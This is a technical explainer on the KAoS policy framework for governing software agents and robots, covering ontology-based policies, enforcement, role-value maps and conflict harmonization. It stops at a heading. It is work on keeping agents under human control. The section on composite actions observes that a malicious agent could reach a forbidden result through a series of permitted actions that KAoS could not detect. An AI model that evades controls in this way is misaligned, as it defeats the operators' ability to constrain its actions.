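# KAoS policy services for software agents and robots: representation, enforcement and deployments

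## What KAoS was for and where it came from

KAoS was a software framework for stating what computer programs and robots may, may not and must do, and for applying those rules from outside the programs' code. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola did most of the work on it, and publications about it run from the mid-1990s to at least 2011.

An operator supervising a dozen robots of several makes might want to keep them all out of an area for an afternoon. With KAoS, she could write one rule barring robots from the area instead of asking each robot's programmers to add a check to the navigation code. The framework would apply the rule to every robot under its control, including any that joined later, until she withdrew it. *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, gives restricting robot movement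 through an area as one use of the 2008 version.

Her rule changes no robot's code, but someone must already have written, for each kind of robot, software that intercepts a movement command before the robot carries it out. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) states that KAoS could in principle govern any platform for which a developer could write such a mechanism. On one platform, an agent network sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, agent developers also had to replace one class reference in their own programs, and agents that kept the default typically received very limited permissions. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) states that policies regulate a system "without changing code", which is a fair description of what happens each time an operator changes a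 rule but too generous for the first installation.

An agent here is a program or robot that acts on someone's behalf without step-by-step human direction. A policy is an enforceable constraint on an actor's performance of a type of action in a given situation. (In reinforcement learning, the same word means a mapping from states to actions.) An authorization policy permits or forbids a type of action. An obligation policy requires an action when some trigger occurs, or waives such a requirement. A policy's modality is the status it gives the action, which can be permitted, forbidden, required or not required. The operator's rule is an authorization policy that forbids an action. The actor in a policy can be a person, one robot, a whole class of robots, or every robot except those of a certain class.

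### The problem the designers set themselves

The two main KAoS papers of 2003 both open with the risk of letting agents work without constant supervision. Such agents can take on tasks that ordinary software cannot, but the same independence means that an agent with a bug, or one built to do harm, can cause severe damage. The designers wanted agents to stay within bounds people set and to keep responding to human control. They also wanted to give agents as much freedom as those bounds allowed, and to readjust the bounds as circumstances changed.

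Other researchers had already tried to give artificial agents social laws. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues (2003), in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, trace the idea to Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s and, among agent researchers, to Shoham and Tennenholtz. Much of the later work used the term "norms". In the paper's account, designers fix norms before the system runs, or agents learn and adopt them through their own deliberation, and incentives and sanctions keep the agents in line. A KAoS policy instead comes from a recognised authority, who can put it into force or withdraw it while the system is running. The agent need not consent to the policy or even know about it. Wherever possible, KAoS blocks a forbidden action when the agent attempts it rather than punishing the agent afterwards.

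Weld and Etzioni, who first discussed what Asimov's First Law would mean for software agents, had the agent take safety conditions into account in its own planning. This works if the planner works, but a buggy planner may get the safety conditions wrong, and a malicious agent has no reason to honour them. A check outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent's planner or cooperation, but it covers only actions that code can intercept, and it is much better at stopping actions than at making sure required ones happen. Uszok and colleagues accepted in 2003 that preventive mechanisms could not enforce obligations. The system could monitor whether an agent had met its obligations and, if it had not, try to fix the problem or reduce the agent's permissions.

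KAoS also had to govern components written by other teams, work on several platforms at once, and accept rule changes while the system was running. It had to keep enforcing rules when parts of the system failed or came under attack. Administrators needed a tool that let them focus on what a rule was meant to achieve and leave the platform details to someone else.

### From message rules to enforceable policies

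The name KAoS is older than most of these aims. It stands for "Knowledgeable Agent-oriented System" in two works titled *KAoS*, a paper from Bradshaw's time at Boeing in the 1990s and a 1997 book chapter by Bradshaw, Dutfield and colleagues. The full name suited a system that supplied its own agents. By 2008, KAoS mostly supplied rules for other people's agents, and its developers used the name without expanding it.

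The 1997 chapter traces the work back to 1988 and a program called MANIAC, which let Macintosh applications exchange messages and carry out coordinated plans. The first version of KAoS came out of a collaboration with Seattle University's software engineering programme that the group began in 1992. *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) instead dates the beginning to the mid-1990s. The dates probably differ because the earlier one refers to an agent architecture, while the 2004 article is about a set of services people use to define policies.

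Boeing wanted the early system to help with technical documents. Agents would find, filter and assemble the right pages for an airplane mechanic's task, drawing on sources that no single person had indexed. One of the first prototypes was simpler, a game of battleship with agents as ship captains. In both applications, agents built by different developers had to understand each other's messages, and existing agent languages didn't define the meaning of messages precisely enough for that.

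KAoS used conversation policies, which are diagrams of which messages may follow which. In the Request policy, agent A sends a request to agent B. B can then carry it out (with or without a closing report), decline, or make a counter-proposal, and A can withdraw at any time. Agents may send only the messages that the diagram permits at that point in the conversation. Every KAoS agent contained a generic component that tracked its conversations against these diagrams.

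These were rules about behaviour, but nearly the opposite of the operator's. Designers fixed them in advance, for speed and because, as Bradshaw and colleagues put it in 1997, researchers had not yet satisfactorily worked out the deeper logic of conversations. The rules also depended on mechanisms inside each agent. By the standards of the 2003 paper, they look more like norms than policies. The Domain Manager, a smaller part of the same design, is a closer precursor to the operator's rule. It admitted agents to a group or kept them out according to policies that a human administrator had set.

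By 2003 Bradshaw was at IHMC, and DARPA and NASA provided most of the funding, with some from the Army Research Laboratory. The sponsors had in mind military coalitions, logistics networks and a softball-sized flying robot for spacecraft, all of which would require KAoS to govern software from many sources. The team now wrote policies in DAML, the DARPA Agent Markup Language, which adds formally defined classes and relations to web data. The basic vocabulary had 79 classes and 41 properties, and developers were expected to extend it for each application. This version could represent both authorizations and obligations and detect conflicts among them, but Uszok and colleagues reported that it could enforce only the authorizations.

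The 2004 version replaced DAML with its successor OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium had approved as a standard. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh joined as co-authors, and the intended uses grew to include web services and grid computing, which need not involve agents. Uszok and colleagues described KAoS as one of the first efforts to represent policy in this family of languages. OWL could not express a rule in which one part of a situation depends on the value of another, so they were adding their own mechanism.

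Four more years of applications led to the redesign of 2008, and the reason was largely the users. Thinking about rules in terms of ontologies and automated reasoning could be "a daunting task for new users", Uszok and colleagues conceded. So they split the framework into three layers:

- At the top, people composed policies as English sentences by clicking on the variable parts.
- The middle layer held the OWL version and did nearly all of the logical reasoning.
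- The bottom layer received each policy in a compiled form, close to a lookup table, and used it to decide on actions as they came up.

The slow reasoning therefore happened when someone wrote or changed a policy, while deciding a robot's next movement took a few milliseconds, according to the developers. They counted "more than 100 classes and properties" in the core vocabulary in 2008, against 120 in 2003, so it seems to have stayed about the same size. The sponsors acknowledged in the paper no longer included NASA and were now Raytheon and the research offices of the US Air Force, Army and Navy.

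KAoS was still being developed in 2011, when *Toward a Flexible Ontology-Based Policy Approach for Network Operations* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues) applied it to the management of complex military networks. Three of the paper's nine authors worked for the US Army at Fort Monmouth, so KAoS still had an interested customer. None of these papers shows whether the Army later fielded the system or points to a version that is maintained today, so it seems safest to treat KAoS as a research programme that has ended.

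### One rule on its way to a robot

The operator's rule passes through five components. She composes it in KPAT, the KAoS Policy Administration Tool, by picking from lists: the actor class Robot, the constraint "forbidden", the action Movement, and the area as an attribute of that movement. KPAT turns her choices into ontology code that she never has to read. A domain manager, which manages a group of agents and other entities (a domain), checks the new policy against those already in force. The directory service stores it, together with the ontologies and the register of known entities. From there the policy goes to the guards. Each guard runs close to the agents it serves and keeps a local copy of the policies that concern them, so it can keep working if the link to the directory service breaks. The enforcer is platform-specific code that had to be written beforehand. When a robot's control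 program issues a command that would take the robot into the area, the enforcer intercepts the command, sends the guard a description of it, and blocks the movement when the guard refuses. In 2003 the enforcer could also hold policies and make the decision itself, but by 2008 that was chiefly the guard's job.

### Why the designers wanted an ontology

An ontology in this sense is a machine-readable vocabulary with logical relations among its terms. Suppose an ontology has the classes Robot and Pioneer (a type of robot that appears in the KAoS papers) and includes the statement that every Pioneer is a Robot. It also lists Robot324, an individual machine, as a Pioneer. The property performedBy links an action to whoever performs it, and the property hasDestination links an action to its destination.

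DAML and OWL are based on description logic, a family of logics in which a program can work out how classes relate. From the two statements about Pioneers, a reasoner infers that Robot324 is a Robot. The class Robot subsumes the class Pioneer, which means that every member of Pioneer must also be a member of Robot. Classes of actions can subsume one another too. If the loading bay is part of the depot, then "a robot moves into the depot" subsumes "a Pioneer moves into the loading bay".

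OWL's open-world assumption fits awkwardly with rule enforcement because a missing statement means "unknown", never "false". In a payroll database, by contrast, anyone missing from the table does not work there. Suppose the operator wants to forbid entry only to robots that lack a collision sensor, and the ontology contains nothing about Robot324's sensors. An OWL reasoner cannot infer that Robot324 lacks a sensor, so it cannot place the robot's movement either inside or outside the forbidden class. This assumption suits the web, where information is always incomplete, but an enforcer must allow or block the movement before it happens. The 2008 design gets a definite decision through the way it defines classes of controlled actions, and each domain has a default answer for actions that no policy covers.

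The designers used an ontology rather than lists of robot names mainly because people state rules at different levels of generality. For example, headquarters might forbid all robots to enter the depot, while a technician permits Robot324 to enter the loading bay. The two rules name different actors and places, so a program that compares only the names would find no connection between them. A reasoner with the ontology can establish that they overlap and so conflict. Both 2003 papers claim that KAoS finds conflicts even when policies describe actors, actions or targets at very different levels of abstraction. The same inference extends existing policies to new types of robot. Once a developer declares a new type to be a subclass of Robot, every policy about robots applies to it.

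Actions, like actors, can be general or specific. In a 2004 example from Uszok and colleagues, an administrator could block a client from a chat service by forbidding that client any communication action with the service as its destination. The core ontology already contained the concepts needed for this policy. A more complex service, such as file transfer, might need new terms for its operations. A developer could add these beneath the general terms, so that broad and narrow policies would work together.

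The rival approach was to write policies in plain XML, as the access-control language XACML does. The KAoS team objected that XML fixes the form of a rule but leaves most of its meaning to agreement among the people who use it, so different groups end up with incompatible versions. I think this is their best argument for systems that several organisations share, but it is weaker for a single operator with one kind of robot. They conceded something similar in 2008, when they wrote that special-purpose languages may sometimes outperform general ones in their own niche.

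An ontology also moves some of the risk to whoever maintains it. If a technician registers a new machine under Vehicle, and nobody has stated that such vehicles are robots, the operator's rule will not stop it at the edge of the area.

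## How a policy is written as a class of actions

Every KAoS policy describes a class of actions, called the controlled action class, and gives one modality to every action in it. In the operator's rule against robots in the area, the class is any movement by a robot that leads into the area. The rule describes these movements rather than listing them because it also covers movements that nobody has yet attempted. When a robot attempts a movement, the policy applies if the movement belongs to the class.

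The policy itself is an individual in the ontology, as Robot324 is. It belongs to one of four classes, which Uszok and colleagues named in 2004 as PositiveAuthorization, NegativeAuthorization, PositiveObligation and NegativeObligation. They correspond to the modalities permitted, forbidden, required and not required. Besides its controlled action class, a policy in the 2003 version had three properties:

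- a priority, which is a number that KAoS uses when policies conflict
- a time stamp recording the last update
- a site of enforcement, which determines where the check takes place

The site of enforcement matters when nobody controls both the actor and the resource. An access rule normally takes effect at the resource it protects. An administrator with no authority over that resource can choose the actor's side instead, so that her system checks the action before it leaves.

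In a KAoS policy, the description of the action includes the circumstances in which the policy applies, so there is no separate "if" clause. The description covers who performs the action, with what, where, and on whom. An obligation policy also needs a trigger, which its author describes in much the same way as an action. Putting the circumstances in the action description makes policies easier to compare, because checking whether two policies can ever apply to the same action means checking whether two classes can share a member, which description-logic reasoners are designed to do.

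### The core ontology and its extensions

The basic vocabulary of 2003 covered actions, actors, groups, places, policies, and resources such as computers and networks. Its actor classes separated people from several kinds of software agent. Most agents could perform only ordinary actions, but some infrastructure agents and authorised people could also perform policy actions, such as approving a policy. Uszok and colleagues made policy actions subject to policy too, so an administrator could write a policy about who may approve policies.

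An administrator could define a group by listing its members in a registry or by specifying something they share, such as a common goal or current location. Membership in the second kind of group changes without anyone editing a list. For example, a policy for all robots in the loading bay applies to a robot once it drives in.

Uszok and colleagues described three relations for actions in the short version of the 2003 paper. One action class can be a subclass of another, an action can be part of a larger one, and an abstract action can be linked by "implementedBy" to an operation in a particular software environment. The third relation connects a term such as "communication" to the method call that an enforcer can intercept.

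By 2008 the core had grown to include states, histories and situations, and consisted of a set of independent OWL files. Application developers typically added three files, one each for actions, actors and other entities. Uszok and colleagues give radio transmission and robot movement as examples of added actions, radio operators and four-legged robots as added actors, and transmission areas, weather and wind as added entities. Every new class had to descend from the corresponding core class, such as Action for actions, so that existing general policies would cover it.

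A vocabulary also needs links to particular things. Developers could describe stable ones, such as a fixed set of robots, as individuals in the ontology. Things that come and go could be registered through a guard while the system was running, or the application could describe them to the guard at the time of the check. Developers could also load whole ontologies at runtime, so they could extend the vocabulary without a restart.

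### The Arabello-HQ policy

The 2003 paper prints one policy in full. In English, the policy forbids members of the Arabello-HQ domain from communicating with anyone outside the domain without encryption. Arabello is a fictional country in the military coalition scenario that the team used for demonstrations.

The sentence contains three conditions on an action. It must be an unencrypted communication, its performer must belong to the domain, and its destination must lie outside. In DAML, each condition becomes a statement about a new class, P1Action. Stripped of its markup, the policy looks like this:

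```
P1Action  subclass of  NonEncryptedCommunicationAction
P1Action  subclass of  (all performedBy values are members of Arabello-HQ)
P1Action  subclass of  (all hasDestination values are non-members of Arabello-HQ)

P1  is a  NegAuthorizationPolicy
      controls                P1Action
      hasSiteOfEnforcement    ActorSite
      hasPriority             1
      hasUpdateTimeStamp      446744445544
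```

The second and third lines are property restrictions. A property restriction is an unnamed class containing whatever meets a condition on one property, and making P1Action a subclass of it imposes the condition on every member of P1Action. The last five lines define the rule P1 as a prohibition that controls P1Action and is checked at the actor's site. Changing NegAuthorizationPolicy to its positive counterpart would permit the same class of messages.

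An administrator could scope a policy in many other ways by changing its restrictions. The policy could apply to listed individuals, a type of agent, or any agents that fit a description, such as "agents running on this host that possess this resource". For properties that hold numbers or text, the 2004 version also accepted ranges written in XML Schema, a standard notation for data types, so a policy could, for example, forbid only movements above a certain speed.

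#### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The three subclass statements work in one direction only. If an action belongs to P1Action, a reasoner can infer that it is unencrypted, that a member of the headquarters performs it, and that it goes to an outsider. Enforcing the policy requires the reverse inference. When an enforcer intercepts an unencrypted message from a headquarters member to an outsider, it must be able to conclude that the message belongs to P1Action, but nothing in the DAML text supports that conclusion.

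Conditions of this kind are necessary but not sufficient for an action to belong to the class. A reasoner can use them to exclude an action, such as sending an encrypted message, but not to establish that an action is in the class, which is the step that triggers the prohibition. For the same reason, a reasoner could not show from these statements alone that a narrower policy's action class lies within P1Action.

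The 2003 system could still block the message because the enforcer's code compared each property value of the intercepted action with the range in the policy, and treated an action that passed every comparison as a member of the class. The definition in the DAML file did not state that meeting these conditions was enough for membership, so another program that read the same file with a standard reasoner would have reached a different result.

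In 2008 Uszok and colleagues reported that KAoS defined controlled action classes by intersection, and gave OWL's open-world assumption as the reason. Applied to the Arabello-HQ example, the definition would be:

```
P1Action  =  NonEncryptedCommunicationAction
             AND (all performedBy values are members of Arabello-HQ)
             AND (all hasDestination values are non-members of Arabello-HQ)
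```

The equals sign makes the conditions sufficient as well as necessary. An action that meets all three is now a member by definition.

Intersection does not entirely remove the open-world problem. If an action's description lists one performer, and she belongs to the headquarters, an OWL reasoner still cannot conclude that *all* the action's performers do, because there might be others nobody has mentioned. It could conclude this if the ontology also stated that an action has exactly one performer. The 2008 guard avoided this problem by, in effect, treating the description as complete. It checked the values in the description against the ranges in the policy without running a full OWL reasoner.

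#### What "all" covers

The third restriction has a less obvious flaw. In description logic, "all values of property *r* are in class *C*" describes the set

{ *x* : for every *y*, if *x* is related to *y* by *r*, then *y* is in *C* }.

An action with no destination satisfies this condition, because it has no destination value that could violate it. A headquarters member's unencrypted communication with no destination would therefore meet the third condition of P1Action, and under the 2008 style of definition the policy would forbid it, although the English sentence does not cover such an action.

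A more serious problem arises if one message can have several destinations. Suppose a headquarters member sends an unencrypted message to an outsider and copies in a colleague at headquarters. P1Action includes only messages whose destinations are all outside the domain, so the prohibition does not apply to this one, even though it was meant to stop outsiders from receiving unencrypted messages. Uszok and colleagues (2003) do not discuss this case. It would not arise on a platform that treated each recipient as a separate communication.

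Replacing "all" with "some" in the third condition fixes both problems. A message with no destination has no outside destination, so it is not prohibited. The message with a copy to a colleague does have an outside destination, so it is prohibited. The policy sentences of 2008 let authors choose between "all" and "some" for each attribute. The right choice depends on the modality. If a policy permits a radio transmission, its author will usually want all the receivers to hold a clearance. If it forbids one, a single receiver without a clearance should be enough for the prohibition to apply.

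### Comparing one part of an action with another

Each condition in the Arabello-HQ policy compares a property with a class fixed in advance, but many ordinary rules compare two properties of the same action. For example, a company might forbid employees to use other departments' printers. OWL alone cannot express this as a general rule, because the class of forbidden printers depends on who is printing. An administrator would have to write a separate policy for each department, barring its staff from all printers outside it, and add another policy whenever a new department was created.

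The team ran into the problem while applying KAoS to web services. Their simplest example in 2004 was a loop communication, in which the source and destination are the same. A harder example was a rule that a service may return a calculation's results only to the parties that supplied the data, or to others those parties have authorised.

The missing device was already known in the literature as a role-value map, "role" being the older description-logic term for a property. A role-value map starts from one individual, follows two chains of properties, and compares the sets of values at their ends. For a print action, the first chain might run from the action to the person performing it and then to that person's department, and the second from the action to the printer and then to the department that owns it.

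KAoS supported four comparisons in the 2008 version. In the table, *A* and *B* are the two sets of values.

| Comparison | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sets are equal | *A* = *B* | The user's department (*A*) is the printer's owner (*B*) |
| One set contains all of the other | *A* ⊇ *B* | The clearance holders (*A*) include every receiver of a transmission (*B*) |
| The sets share at least one value | *A* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅ | Sender (*A*) and receiver (*B*) have a credential in common |
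| The sets share no value | *A* ∩ *B* = ∅ | The user (*A*) belongs to no department that owns the printer (*B*) |

Uszok and colleagues illustrate equality with the printer rule, but a prohibition has to describe the actions to be blocked, which here are those where the departments differ. The fourth comparison describes them directly, because it holds when two sets share no value. Equality suits a corresponding permission, in a domain that forbids whatever no policy permits. The two versions give different results for an employee who works for both accounts and sales and uses a printer that accounts owns. The permission does not cover her, because her departments and the printer's owner are not equal sets. The prohibition doesn't cover her either, because the two sets share a value. An administrator has to decide whether to allow such cases before choosing a comparison.

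#### Why role-value maps are dangerous for a reasoner

KL-ONE, the knowledge-representation system from which description logics descend, included general role-value maps. In *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable*, Schmidt-Schauß (1988) proved that no program can always determine, in finite time, whether one class description in that language subsumes another. Description logics had left out general role-value maps to avoid this problem.

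The proof turns a problem already known to be unsolvable into a question about classes. A group, in algebra, can be given by a set of symbols and some equations between strings of those symbols, and the word problem asks whether a further equation follows from the given ones. Work by Novikov and Boone in the 1950s had established that no algorithm answers this question for every group. Schmidt-Schauß translated it as follows:

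1. Each symbol of the group becomes a property, so a string of symbols becomes a chain of properties.
2. An equation between two strings becomes a role-value map requiring the two chains to end in the same set of values.
3. An additional property, *R*, leads from a starting individual to a set of individuals. The class *C* requires that following any symbol's property from this set leads back to the same set, and that all the given equations hold for each individual in it.
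4. The class *D* requires that the equation in question holds for each individual in the set.

*D* subsumes *C* exactly when the equation follows from the given ones. A program that could always decide subsumption would therefore solve the word problem for every group, which is impossible.

The construction uses only conjunction, restrictions of the "all" and "some" kind, and role-value maps that test for equality, so removing the other three comparisons from KAoS would not have made subsumption decidable. Schmidt-Schauß pointed out that subsumption is decidable if every property has at most one value, though it can still take a lot of computation. KAoS could hardly adopt that restriction, because a transmission can have many receivers and a user can hold many credentials. *Description Logics Go Second-Order* (2023) uses the fact that reasoning is undecidable even in EL, a very small logic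 with little beyond conjunction and "some" restrictions, once it includes unrestricted role-value maps.

#### How KAoS limited their use

In *Applying KAoS Services to Ensure Policy Compliance for Semantic Web Services Workflow*, Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) wrote that they were extending the framework beyond description logic "in a carefully controlled manner". Their main control was to evaluate role-value maps on single actions. When deciding on an action, KAoS first checked whether it satisfied the ordinary OWL part of the policy's action class, and evaluated the role-value map only if it did.

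This is easy to check for one print job. The program looks up the user's department and the printer's owner, then compares the two short lists. The check involves only one action with known values, so the undecidability result, which concerns all the actions that two descriptions could ever cover, does not apply.

The theorem does matter when comparing whole policies. In 2004 the team had only begun to explore, with Stanford University, how to extend its reasoner to subsumption over role-value maps, and in 2008 the subsumption reasoner still ignored them. Uszok and colleagues explained that when it found a relation between two policies, it was "still up to the manager" to determine whether the role-value maps kept the policies from overlapping. They do not make clear whether the manager is a person or a software component.

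Suppose one policy permits employees to use their own department's printers and another forbids them to use any other department's. If each employee and each printer has a single department, no print job can fall under both. But without the role-value maps, both policies cover the same class, "an employee prints", and appear to contradict each other. Dropping a condition can only make a class larger, so when KAoS checks for overlaps, it may report a false conflict, but the omission won't make it miss a real one. Omitting a condition is riskier when deciding whether one policy lies wholly inside another, because a reasoner may conclude that a broad policy covers all of a narrow one when it actually covers only part.

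Role-value maps also weakened an advantage the team claimed for OWL. The team wrote in 2004 that any tool that supported OWL could analyse KAoS policies independently, because the policies were encoded purely in OWL. For role-value maps, they borrowed the notation of the Semantic Web Rule Language, a proposed companion to OWL that was still unsettled, and isolated the code that produced it so that they could replace it later. An ordinary OWL reasoner could read that notation as data but would not apply the comparison it expressed.

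### History, state and place

Some conditions concern the world around an action rather than the action's properties. The 2003 system used a separate condition monitor for conditional policies, an approach its developers called ad hoc. The 2008 version gave every policy a situation, with a history and a set of variables describing its current state, and policy writers could add conditions on the history or the variables.

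A history condition counts earlier actions. Its author fills in an actor, an action, a minimum number of occurrences and a period of time. For example, a policy could forbid a user access to a system if the user has had at least two failed logins in the last five days. A state condition refers to the current value of a variable. One policy on how often to issue weather reports might apply only in bad weather, while another might apply when the temperature is above 75 and the sunlight is bright.

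Spatial conditions matter most for the operator's rule. The team built the KAoS Spatial Reasoning Component (KSPARC) to handle them. It represents regions as polygons, which people can define while the system is running. It can work out whether an object is inside a region, how far apart two objects are, and whether one is visible from the other's position. It also translates between points of view, so that "my right" becomes "your left" for someone facing the speaker. A policy could thus require a robot to stay to the right of an astronaut, wherever the astronaut was.

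An OWL reasoner is poorly suited to counting failed logins or measuring distances, so KAoS assigned these jobs to other components. Developers could plug a history monitor, a state monitor and the spatial reasoner into a guard, and link them to terms in the ontology. The policy's author still saw one vocabulary, but her condition worked at runtime only if somebody had supplied the right monitor and the monitor was accurate. For example, a rule about robots in an area relied on the robots' estimates of where they were. In 2008, the KAoS developers listed uncertainty in the information used for policy checks as a subject for future research.

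### Actions made up of other actions

People often want to control an activity that takes several commands to carry out. For example, an operator might forbid robots to remove equipment from a depot. A robot would do this by picking something up, driving to the gate and passing through it, and each step may be harmless by itself. To enforce the rule, KAoS would have to detect that the steps together amount to a removal.

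Uszok and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that neither the ontology nor the reasoning adequately supported composite actions. The ontology included a part-of relation between actions, so a developer could record that driving to the gate is part of removing equipment. But the reasoning was not sufficient to apply a policy on a whole action to its parts, or to recognise the whole action when an agent performed the parts one by one. The team planned to let policy authors compose high-level policies from sets of simple ones, and to borrow ideas from DAML-S, a language for describing web services and the processes they carry out.

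By 2004, KAoS could check the steps of a workflow, which is a planned sequence of service calls, before anything ran. Because a planned step does not yet have all its values filled in, KAoS treated it as a class of actions and compared it with the classes that policies controlled. If the step lay entirely within a forbidden class, it was forbidden. If it partly overlapped with one, KAoS could determine only that some ways of carrying it out might be allowed.

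This analysis still treated each step separately. Both 2004 papers leave for future work how to account for a step's context, including the other processes in the workflow and the constructs that order them. The 2008 paper does not return to composite actions. A history condition would help with the depot, since a policy could forbid a robot to pass the gate if it had picked something up in the last hour. But that policy would also stop a robot that had since put the item down, so the policy writer would have to foresee which sequences matter and find a condition that distinguishes them.

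This weakness is a problem for a framework meant to contain buggy or malicious agents. An agent that needs a forbidden result can look for a series of permitted actions that produces it, and KAoS as described in these papers had no general way to detect such a series.

### Writing policies in KPAT

KPAT generated code like the Arabello-HQ example from an administrator's choices, and the developers never expected administrators to write it themselves. The ontology determined which choices KPAT offered. To create the Arabello-HQ policy in the 2003 version, an administrator would first have selected the domain's members as actors. KPAT would then query the ontology for the action classes those actors could perform. Once she had picked unencrypted communication, KPAT would look up the properties of that class, including its destination, and then the classes and individuals that could serve as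 destinations. When she committed the policy, KPAT would build the new action class and write the DAML.

The menus prevented some mistakes. An administrator could not give a movement an encryption setting if the ontology did not define one for movements. The 2003 tool also listed only actions that had a registered enforcer, so an administrator could not put into force a policy that no part of the system could carry out. Developers could attach custom editors for types of policy that needed them, and KPAT opened the matching editor when the user chose the corresponding action class.

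In the 2008 version, the starting point was a generic sentence:

> [Actor] is [constrained] to perform [controlled action] which has [any attributes]

Each bracketed part was a link that opened a list of choices. KPAT narrowed the options with each selection, and the operator could create new classes and individuals without leaving the tool. Operators could also build a policy through two other interfaces. A wizard asked for one decision at a time, and a template editor let someone prepare a shorter form for a common type of policy, so that users did not have to repeat the same selections. Software could create policies directly through a programming interface.

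The claims for KPAT's ease of use come from its developers. In 2003 they described it as a tool for administrators without extensive training, but listed simplifying its interface as future work. In 2008 they wrote that the wizard made the experience "as simple and foolproof as possible". None of the KAoS papers of 2003, 2004 and 2008 discussed here reports a user study or gives figures for how long people took to write a policy or how often they got one wrong.

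A study would have been most useful for policies that are well formed but don't mean what their author intended. KPAT could stop an administrator from choosing a property that an action doesn't have, but it could not detect that she had picked "all" where she needed "some", or had required two departments to be equal when they only had to overlap. The 2008 paper mentions that KPAT included analysis and test options, which might have helped her catch such errors, but it does not describe these options.

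## How conflicts between policies are found and settled

KAoS looked for conflicts whenever somebody added or changed a policy, because an enforcer must have a single instruction for each action it intercepts. A new policy might contradict one that somebody else may have written months earlier.

Conflicts can also arise even when no policy has changed. For example, a robot that joins a second domain comes under the rules of both. Uszok and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that a change in an actor's status, such as an agent moving to another host or joining another domain, may require a new check for conflicts.

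### Three kinds of conflict

KAoS could detect three conflicts between modalities:

- **Permitted against forbidden.** A technician permits Robot324 to enter the loading bay, while headquarters forbids all robots to enter the depot.
- **Required against not required.** One policy requires robots to acknowledge every command, and another waives the acknowledgement for certain commands, as some policies for human-robot teams later did.
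- **Required against forbidden.** One policy requires a robot with a low battery to radio its base, and another forbids radio transmissions from the area it is in.

The other pairings are compatible. An action can be permitted whether or not it is required, and waiving a duty to do something forbidden creates no contradiction.

Two policies with opposed modalities conflict only if some action could fall under both, meaning that their action classes are not disjoint. KAoS tested for this with the Java Theorem Prover (JTP), a reasoner from Stanford University, which compared the actors and other properties as well as the type of action.

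Under OWL's open-world assumption, which DAML shares, a reasoner can prove two classes disjoint only if the ontology contains grounds for doing so. If nobody has stated that boats and robots are separate, the reasoner cannot rule out a robotic boat. Uszok and colleagues counted two policies as conflicting when the prover determined that their classes were "not disjoint". They did not say whether the prover had to establish an overlap or only fail to rule one out. The second test is safer, but it would report many false conflicts if the ontology's developers had left out statements that classes are disjoint.

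### The algorithm of 2003

The original method ran in five steps:

1. KAoS loads the ontologies and the policies into the theorem prover.
2. It sorts the policies by precedence, with the most important at the top.
3. Starting from the top, it compares each policy with every policy below it. A pair conflicts if the modalities are opposed and the action classes are not disjoint.
4. It removes the lower-ranked policy of a conflicting pair and tries to replace it with a version changed as little as possible. The developers called this step harmonization, and it can produce no replacement, one or several.
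5. Each replacement inherits the rank and time stamp of the policy it came from, and KAoS keeps a pointer to the original.

Because the algorithm works from the top down, the highest-ranked policy never changes. By the time the algorithm reaches any other policy, it has already removed the parts that conflict with higher-ranked ones. The pointer to the original policy is needed in case somebody later withdraws a higher-ranked one. Without the original, the lower-ranked policy would keep a gap that was no longer justified.

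In 2003, KAoS ranked policies by a numeric priority and the time of the last update, with larger numbers and later updates taking precedence. A policy whose author gave no number could inherit one from the author or from the class of action. The time stamp presumably broke ties, so a newer policy would override an older one of the same priority. An operator could then ban something quickly, but a careless new permission could also override an old ban.

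### Rewriting the lower-ranked policy

Harmonization treats a policy as a set of cases, one for every combination of an actor, an action and the action's other properties. Such a set is a Cartesian product. Let *L* be the lower-ranked policy and *H* the higher-ranked one, each with *n* properties. KAoS has to keep the cases in *L* that are not in *H*, written *L* \ *H*, and express them as new policies that are themselves products:

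```
L  =  L1 × L2 × … × Ln
H  =  H1 × H2 × … × Hn

L \ H  =  S1 ∪ S2 ∪ … ∪ Sn

Sk  =  (L1 ∩ H1) × … × (Lk-1 ∩ Hk-1)  ×  (Lk \ Hk)  ×  Lk+1 × … × Ln
```

The piece *Sk* contains the cases in *L* that fall within *H* on the first *k* − 1 properties and outside it on property *k*, whatever their later properties are. Every case in *L* that is not in *H* has a first property on which it falls outside *H*, so it belongs to exactly one piece.

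Suppose a permission covers agents A, B and C, the actions "send" and "move", and destinations inside and outside a domain. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. A higher-ranked prohibition covers agents B and C, the action "send" and outside destinations, which makes 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 cases. Harmonization replaces the permission with three narrower ones:

| New permission | Agents | Actions | Destinations | Cases |
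|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S*1 | A | send, move | inside, outside | 4 |
| *S*2 | B, C | move | inside, outside | 4 |
| *S*3 | B, C | send | inside | 2 |

The three cover 10 cases, the original 12 minus the 2 that the prohibition covers. If the prohibition had covered all 12, every piece would have been empty and the permission would have disappeared.

Taking the properties in a different order gives different pieces with the same total. If the order were destination, action, agent, the first piece would allow any agent to do either action inside (6 cases), the second would allow any agent to move outside (3 cases), and the third would allow A to send outside (1 case). This version is easier to read, but KAoS always began with the actors.

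A conflict with a higher-ranked policy can split a policy into as many pieces as the policy has properties, and a conflict with a second higher-ranked policy can split those pieces again. A permission with three properties could therefore become nine permissions after two conflicts.

Policies with role-value maps, which the team began adding in 2004, do not fit the formula. For example, the rule that employees may use only their own department's printers is not a Cartesian product, because combining one list of users with one list of printers cannot describe it.

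Messages with several destinations cause a subtler problem. Suppose all the policies use "all" restrictions, and agent B sends a single message to two recipients, one inside the domain and one outside. The original permission covers the message because both destinations are on its list, and the prohibition does not apply because one destination is inside. None of the three replacements covers the message, since *S*3 requires every destination to be inside. Harmonization would then withdraw permission for an action that was never in conflict. Jung and colleagues describe the rewriting as intersections and differences of the properties' ranges, which would have this effect.

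### Harmonization in the Arabello scenario

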